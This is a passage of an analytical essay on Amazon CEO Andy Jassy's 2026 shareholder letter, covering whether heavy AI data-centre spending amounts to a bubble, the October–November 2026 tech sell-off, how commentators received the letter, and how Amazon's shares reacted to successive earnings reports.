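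Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, proposed a different test in January. He said AI won't be a bubble if its benefits spread widely, and that a telltale sign of a bubble would be people talking only about technology companies. By that test, the work on freelance projects and mathematics is a good sign, but it is a bad sign that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on their profits has stayed flat.

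AI's abilities are not overhyped, at least compared with what most people would have said a year ago. Claims about how quickly it will change ordinary businesses are much less certain.

Rapid progress doesn't rule out a bubble either, because customers may get most of the benefit. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England expects some open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to cost less to use than the leading laboratories' models. If good AI becomes very cheap, it may spread faster than expected and still disappoint the investors who paid for it.

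### Is the industry building too much?

Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, would need roughly $67 billion a year from customers, after running costs, for the first five years to earn 10% a year before tax on one year's spending on AI and cloud data centres. Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion in the third quarter, or about $205 billion a year at that pace. The estimate assumes that three-quarters of the combined total, about $320 billion, goes to AI and cloud data centres. It also assumes that five-eighths of that buys chips and servers that last five years, and the rest buys buildings and equipment that last 20.

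AWS and Google Cloud together had nearly $29 billion more revenue in the third quarter than a year earlier, or about $114 billion more at an annual rate. AWS has a little over half of its revenue left after running costs and before capital spending. If the same is true of Google Cloud, about $60 billion a year of the extra revenue is left before capital spending.

To justify their 2026 spending, the two companies would therefore have to add slightly more revenue than they did in the past year and then keep it. That is demanding but not absurd. The comparison is imperfect because Alphabet also uses its data centres for search. The bigger problem is that both companies expect to spend significantly more in 2027, so last year's growth won't be enough for long.

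Jassy also offered some new evidence of a shortage in October. He said AI labs were willing to pay very high premiums for power and chips, although they are paying partly with investors' money.

Companies can together overbuild even when each one behaves sensibly. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, argued in 2024 that the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" than the risk of overinvesting. That view is reasonable for a single company, because a cloud provider without capacity loses customers for years. But if three companies each build enough to serve 40% of a market, they have together built 20% more than it needs.

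In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used a qualifier much like Jassy's, saying he was worried about the world's plans for computing capacity but not OpenAI's. He complained of "unsustainable silliness" among neoclouds (young companies that rent out AI chips) and thought some of them had neither the revenue nor the buyers to support their plans. Altman and Jassy could both be right if the excess is confined to small companies. But Jassy's confidence depends partly on Altman's, because OpenAI is one of AWS's largest customers.

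Debt is the main reason central banks are worried. The Bank of England estimates that hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data-centre networks, will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025. It puts their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion. The commitments include guarantees to separate companies that own data centres, which make it harder for outsiders to see who would bear a loss. *'Not everybody always wins'* (Dina, 2026) gives a broader figure of about $450 billion for AI debt issued this year.

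Overbuilding is riskier for a company that has borrowed heavily than for one spending its own cash, because the borrower may have to repay its debts before demand catches up. Many fibre companies went bankrupt this way. Interest still takes only a small part of Amazon's profit, so the danger is greater for the neoclouds.

In its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank of England credits AI investment with supporting global growth, but describes its financing as increasingly "complex, circular and opaque". The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) similarly accepts that AI may bring large productivity gains, but warns that share prices depend on "very ambitious earnings expectations" and that circular financing makes the underlying demand hard to measure.

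Central banks are supposed to look for things that could go wrong, so their warnings are not forecasts. These warnings can also come very early. In December 2025 the Bank of England compared American share prices to those before the dotcom crash, according to the BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk*. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, was still setting records ten months later.

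### The sell-off of October and November 2026

Those records ended in October. On the 29th, after Alphabet reported its third-quarter results, its shares fell 12.6%, their worst day since they began trading in 2004. Associated Press' *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026) described industry-wide worries that AI wouldn't produce as much profit as investors had hoped, and that borrowing to buy chips had become expensive. Amazon's shares fell the next day, although AWS had just reported its fastest growth in nearly five years. Portfolio manager Joe Tigay said AI investing was leaving its "hopes and dreams phase" and entering a "'show me' phase", according to Associated Press' *The sell-off for tech stocks deepens* (2026).

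Alphabet's results gave little reason to doubt demand for AI. Google Cloud's revenue had doubled and its operating income had tripled, to $11.1 billion. But Alphabet's free cash flow was −$9.1 billion for the quarter, and Google earned less from advertising in AI Mode, its chatbot-style search, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026). Tom Davenport, a professor at Babson College who studies AI, called the fall in Alphabet's share price an overreaction in Marketplace's *Here's why Alphabet stock plummeted today* (2026), because he expected Google to find ways to make money from AI search.

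The losses were narrow at first, and four out of five companies in the S&P 500 rose on the day Alphabet fell. They spread much more widely in November. *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) reports that between 6 October and 20 November, Nvidia lost 47.5% of its value, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index 17.9% and the S&P 500 11.6%. Prices had partly recovered by 26 November.

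Falls this large suggest that many investors no longer thought October's prices were justified, but they don't prove there was a bubble. Interest rates had also risen, and in October the yield on ten-year US government bonds reached its highest level since 2002. When investors can earn more from safe bonds, they pay less for distant profits. At a required return of 8% a year, $1 of profit ten years from now is worth about 46 cents today. At 9% it is worth about 42 cents, a fall of about 9% even if nobody has changed their mind about AI.

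Nvidia's 14% fall on 20 November also followed reports that US regulators were investigating its accounting, according to IANS's *Nasdaq posts worst week since Covid-19 pandemic over AI-linked fears* (2026). Anthropic's shares dropped 8% that day but still closed above the $83 at which the company had sold them. Investors were evidently still willing to buy shares in AI companies, but at lower prices.

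### Evidence that could settle the question

Once the shortage ends, the rent for older chips will be one of the best tests of whether cloud companies overbuilt. If three-year-old chips still rent for most of their original rate, the spending was probably justified. If rents collapse and cloud companies start postponing sites they have already begun, they built too much.

Now that Anthropic is public, its quarterly accounts will provide another test. If its computing commitments shrink relative to revenue because revenue keeps growing, its suppliers' contracts become safer. But if they shrink because Anthropic has renegotiated them, demand was weaker than it looked.

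New contracts with banks, manufacturers and hospitals would be better evidence against a bubble than larger contracts with AI laboratories. Those customers would also have to report higher profits or lower costs from AI, since otherwise they would have little reason to renew.

Even if AWS fills every data centre, investors could still have overpaid for shares, so share prices need a separate test. Nvidia's shares would have to rise by about 90% from their 20 November level to return to their early October price. If Nvidia's profits eventually justify that price, it wasn't a bubble, and the investors who sold in November were wrong.

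## How investors and commentators received the letter

Jassy was writing to shareholders who had recently lost a lot of money. Amazon's shares fell 8% after he announced the $200 billion plan in February, according to On the Seams' *Amazon’s 2025 Annual Report*, a newsletter post subtitled "Everything's growing and Wall Street hates it". Modern Retail's *What Amazon CEO Andy Jassy’s annual letter to shareholders didn’t say* (2026) puts the loss at more than $450 billion of market value. Amazon was worth about $2.5 trillion at the start of the year, so an 8% fall accounts for only about $200 billion of the loss, and the shares must have kept falling afterwards.

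On the February earnings call, analysts asked Jassy twice whether there were any guardrails on capital spending. According to On the Seams' summary, he replied that this was a unique opportunity and Amazon would spend accordingly. In the letter, Jassy writes, "We're not going to be conservative in how we play this," and uses the six claims to explain why Amazon is spending so much, but he still doesn't really say what would make it stop.

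### Why the shares rose on 9 April

Amazon's shares closed at $233.65 on the day of the letter, up 5.6%, according to Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update*. The rise added more than $130 billion to the company's market value, but the letter was not the only cause.

Amazon's shares were already recovering before the letter. Malik (2026), in *AMZN Stock Turns Positive For 2026 On AWS Momentum*, reports that they gained more than 13% over the four trading days ending 9 April, so they must have risen about 7% in the three days before the letter. The Nasdaq index rose about 3.5% in those three days. Much of the market's rise that week followed news of a two-week ceasefire in the war with Iran.

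The market was much calmer on the day itself. The S&P 500 rose 0.6% and the Nasdaq 0.8% (Associated Press, 2026), so the general rise explains less than one percentage point of Amazon's 5.6% gain. Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as Middle East peace talks lift sentiment* (2026) reported that companies selling non-essential consumer goods and services led the gains. That sector rose 2.5%, but it includes Amazon, whose own gain accounts for part of the rise.

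Amazon had other news that day. Moadel (2026), in *Amazon Gains 5% on Shareholder Letter, Globalstar Deal*, calls the letter the "primary driver" of the rise but also mentions a pharmacy partnership with the drug maker Eli Lilly and reports that Amazon was in talks to buy Globalstar, a satellite company. He thought each of these alone could have moved the shares. Amazon also announced plans to invest $25 billion in data centres in Mississippi, and *Stock Market Update* mentions that several other headlines about big cloud companies were helping AI shares.

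The letter was probably still the largest cause of the rise. Takeover talks usually raise the target's shares more than the buyer's, and plans for more data centres had upset investors in February. But the shares were up only 1.5% before the market opened, even though Reuters' *Amazon cloud unit's annualized AI revenue exceeds $15 billion, CEO Jassy says* (2026) had already reported the main figures. Few people trade at that hour, and investors may have needed time to read the ten-page letter. The other news may also have caused much of the later rise.

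### What the first reports picked out

AWS's AI revenue figure got the most attention. Reuters wrote that investors and analysts had waited years for it. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy highlights AI growth in annual shareholder letter* (2026) suggested it as one possible reason the shares rose. Constellation Research's *Amazon CEO Jassy's 2025 shareholder letter* (2026) listed it as the first takeaway, followed by the capital spending plan, the two customers who wanted all the Graviton capacity, and the savings Jassy expects from Trainium. Malik quoted an analyst who called the letter Jassy's "most impactful" yet.

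Amazon's AI revenue was $15 billion a year, less than a tenth of what the company planned to spend in 2026. Investors who found the number reassuring must have been thinking about its growth or the customer commitments rather than its size.

Some coverage made Jassy's claims sound stronger than they were. Reuters reported that the chips business had doubled its run rate from the $10 billion Amazon gave in February, but the newer figure also includes Nitro, so the two aren't comparable.

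SiliconANGLE made the customer commitments sound larger than Jassy had said. It placed his statement that customers had committed to "a substantial portion of it" directly after the $200 billion total, but he was referring only to AWS's share of that total.

GeekWire called the letter a "data-heavy defense" of Amazon's biggest bets. It didn't say whether the defense succeeded, but it did say that Jassy was implicitly asking shareholders for patience. He wanted them to remember that they had been patient with AWS and had done well out of it.

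### "Of course, he has to say that"

The Daily Upside's *In CapEx Manifesto, Amazon CEO Defends Billions in AI Investments* was less favorable. It paraphrased Jassy's line about a "once-in-a-lifetime opportunity" as "What bubble?" and added, "Of course, he has to say that."

This is a fair objection to some parts of the letter. A chief executive who has just committed $200 billion will tell shareholders he expects a good return whether the spending is going well or badly, so shareholders learn almost nothing from his "strong conviction".

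The objection is weaker against the AI revenue figure, because a chief executive who publishes a false number can get into serious legal trouble. But Jassy could choose when to publish it. Investors had wanted a figure for years, and he gave them one when it was large enough to compare favourably with AWS's early revenue. He also chose not to disclose the return on the capital, which they wanted to know at least as much.

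### Sellers and advertising

Other readers focused more on what Jassy had left out. Juozas Kaziukėnas, an independent analyst who follows Amazon's marketplace, told Modern Retail that the absence of the businesses that sell through Amazon was "striking". Those businesses account for more than 60% of the items sold on Amazon. Modern Retail checked the letters back to 2016 and found that this was the first without the word "seller". The 2017 letter had a section on the marketplace.

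Kaziukėnas also said that the letter didn't mention brands. That isn't quite right, because Jassy wrote that Amazon's advertising delivers "strong returns for brands", but Kaziukėnas's larger point holds. He acknowledged that what happens in the marketplace may not be notable to investors, the letter's main audience, but he thought Amazon had both successes to report and complaints to answer.

Jassy did not discuss sellers in the letter, though they had been complaining about new fees, slower payments and a fuel and logistics surcharge. Three weeks later, Amazon's finance chief, Brian Olsavsky, told analysts that the surcharge was partly offsetting higher transport costs, according to MarketBeat. He also praised sellers as important contributors to Amazon's selection and prices.

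Jassy didn't mention Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, even though he predicted that AI would reinvent every customer experience. Kaziukėnas thought that Rufus was promising but "not yet so important" as a business, and that AWS was a much bigger opportunity. That seems right, since the sales Amazon credits to Rufus are about 2% of its sales outside AWS. Jassy also didn't address brands' complaints that two other AI features, Buy for Me and Shop Direct, had listed their products on Amazon without permission. Amazon later objected quickly when Meta's assistant entered Amazon's store.

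The letter's scant mention of advertising matters more to shareholders. Amazon's advertising revenue grew 23% in the fourth quarter of 2025 and reached $68.6 billion for the year, more than four times the AI run rate that Jassy highlighted. PPC Land (2026) reports that Alan Lewis, a former product leader at Amazon, complained on LinkedIn that the letter gave advertising only one sentence, and called it perhaps the company's most important growth engine.

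People in the industry offered several explanations for how little the letter said about advertising. Carson Henry, who runs [cognition], thought Jassy was playing to small investors, who don't find advertising exciting. Bismit Boruah, who works in digital advertising, suggested that the business was doing so well that it needed no discussion. Sunny Youn, a former Amazon employee now at Meta, said that Jassy doesn't care about advertising and is focused on AI chips and AWS.

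Henry's explanation fits best with the rest of the letter. Shareholders had sold because of the spending on AI, so Jassy had to defend it, and nobody was worried about advertising in April. But advertising helps pay for the data centres, and Jassy's argument for patience depends on the rest of Amazon staying healthy until AWS's new investments pay off. On the April call, Wolfe Research analyst Shweta Khajuria asked him what would happen to advertising if AI agents did people's shopping. He replied that he thought the change would be good for the business.

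### Swipes at Nvidia, Intel and Starlink

Jassy wrote that virtually all AI had so far run on Nvidia's chips, "but a new shift has started". Semafor's *Amazon takes a jab at Nvidia over chips shift* (2026) called this an "unusual jab at a close partner" because Amazon still depends heavily on Nvidia. The Daily Upside described his praise for the partnership as back-handed compliments, since he then said that customers want better value than they are getting.

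Semafor saw the remark as part of a wider trend of AI companies trying to control as many layers of the business as they can. Nvidia, for example, had started offering its own AI models and software for businesses, so it now competes with the AI labs that buy its chips. Amazon has moved in the other direction, from renting out computers to designing the chips inside them. Semafor also cautioned that Amazon's and Google's chips aren't exact replacements for Nvidia's.

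The remark may also have helped Amazon negotiate with Nvidia. Amazon is one of Nvidia's largest customers, and a customer that can credibly threaten to buy less can more easily negotiate a lower price.

Jassy was more diplomatic on the April call. He said Amazon had "immense respect" for Nvidia and would be its partner for as long as he could foresee, but he maintained that Amazon would have a very large chips business of its own.

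The Daily Upside counted Intel as another target, because Jassy had cited Graviton's success against Intel's chips as a model for Trainium. Investors don't seem to have taken this as bad news for Intel. Its shares had risen nearly 50% since the end of March, and on the day of the letter it announced a wider chip partnership with Google.

The third supposed swipe was at SpaceX's satellite internet service, Starlink, though Jassy didn't name it. He wrote that Amazon's rival service, Leo, would upload data six to eight times faster than services customers could already get, and download it twice as fast. On the April call he said uploads would be about six times faster. Leo hadn't yet opened to customers, so he was comparing a forecast with a service people could already buy.

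### The letter on the April earnings call

Much of what Jassy told analysts on 29 April repeated the letter, often almost word for word. In the first question, Eric Sheridan of Goldman Sachs cited the letter and asked how much Amazon would need to invest over the next couple of years to serve the customers it had signed. Jassy discussed demand and chips at length before saying, "I don't have a new update on capital." He expected the amount to be significant.

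Justin Post of Bank of America also cited the letter and asked how Amazon could sell racks of Trainium to other companies when it was already short of capacity. Both analysts asked about the consequences if demand was strong, and neither challenged the claim that it was. Those consequences are a harder subject for Jassy because strong demand means more spending.

The shares fell after those results. D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon’s cloud sales are growing the most in 15 quarters*, attributed the fall to fears about spending on AI. The letter was supposed to settle those fears, but three weeks later they were affecting the share price again.

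The table shows how the shares reacted to each set of results and to the letter.

| When | AWS growth just reported | Amazon's spending plan | Reaction of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 24% | $200 billion announced | Fell 8% |
| 9 April (the letter) | No new figure | $200 billion defended | Rose 5.6% |
| Late April | 28% | Largely unchanged | Fell |
| July | 37% | Raised to $220 billion | "Leaped", according to Choe |
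| October | 39.3% | $220 billion, and significantly more in 2027 | Fell about 7% after hours, but only 1.4% by the next day's close |

AWS's growth improved in all four sets of results, but Amazon's shares fell after three of them. Spending alone doesn't explain the pattern either. Choe (2026) reports that the shares rose sharply on 31 July, after the company had raised its spending plan by $20 billion and its free cash flow had turned negative. Investors were evidently willing to accept higher spending that month, when AWS's growth had jumped by nine percentage points in one quarter.

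### What investors were weighing in October

The October results gave them less to be pleased about. The figures below come from Frazer's *Amazon Q3 earnings* (2026), Herrera and D'Innocenzio.

| | Amazon's figure | What analysts expected |
|---|---|---|
| AWS revenue | $46.0 billion | $45.6 billion |
| AWS growth | 39.3% | 38.2% |
| Total revenue | $201.9 billion | $202.2 billion |
| Earnings per share | $1.89 | $1.97 |
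| Advertising growth | 12% | More |
| Forecast of fourth-quarter sales | $240–247 billion | $244.2 billion |
| Forecast of fourth-quarter operating income | $28.5–33.5 billion | More |

A share price reflects what investors expect, so it responds to surprises. AWS grew at its fastest rate in nearly five years, but that was only about one percentage point above what analysts had predicted. AWS's revenue beat their estimate by about $0.4 billion, but Amazon's total revenue still fell short, so the rest of the company must have missed by roughly $0.6 billion.

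Amazon said the earlier Prime Day lowered its sales growth by about four percentage points. That can't explain much of the miss, because Amazon had announced the change in April, giving analysts six months to adjust their estimates.

Advertising was one of the weak spots, with growth falling from 22% in the first quarter to 12%. Prime Day probably explains part of the slowdown, since fewer shoppers see fewer advertisements, but analysts had expected better. Investors cited advertising, which Jassy had covered in one sentence, as one of their reasons for worrying.

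Investors also had to consider Amazon's deeply negative free cash flow and its plans to spend significantly more in 2027. In *盘后股价下跌超7%，亚马逊高额资本支出“吓坏”华尔街*, 陆 (2026) blames capital spending for the after-hours fall of more than 7% in Amazon's share price. The headline describes Wall Street as frightened by the spending.

It's hard to know how much each worry contributed. An early Associated Press report, published by ABC News as *Amazon's 3Q results miss analysts' estimates, but posts solid sales gains* (2026), attributed the fall to investors' focus on the core business. By that evening, D'Innocenzio's updated version had added worries about cash. These explanations are informed guesses, because nobody can interview everyone who sold.

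Amazon's shares fell more than 7% despite Jassy's forecast of more than 40% growth, Bishop (2026) reported in *AWS growth hits 39%, its fastest in nearly five years*. In March, Jassy had told employees that AI could help AWS reach $600 billion in annual sales, twice his earlier estimate, according to Reuters. He raised this to $1 trillion in October.

But the 7% figure makes the reaction look worse than it was. It comes from after-hours trading on 29 October, when relatively few people trade and prices can move a lot. Amazon ended the next day down only 1.41%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks tumble amid Big Tech earnings misses, AI spending fears* (2026), while the Nasdaq fell 2.86%. Amazon did better than most technology companies that day. KSL's *Wall Street drops to its worst day since June* attributed the wider sell-off to worries that excitement about AI had pushed prices too high.

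Amazon's shares have lagged the S&P 500 since the letter. Frazer's figures imply that Amazon closed at about $240 on 30 October, around 3% above its price at the end of 9 April, while the index rose 11%. If the count starts a day earlier, to include the jump on the day of the letter, Amazon gained about 9% and the index nearly 12%.

AWS's growth rate had risen from 24% to 39% in that time, as Jassy had said it could with more capacity. By October analysts were predicting 38% growth, so they no longer doubted that customers wanted what AWS was building, but they were less sure how much of the money would be left for shareholders.
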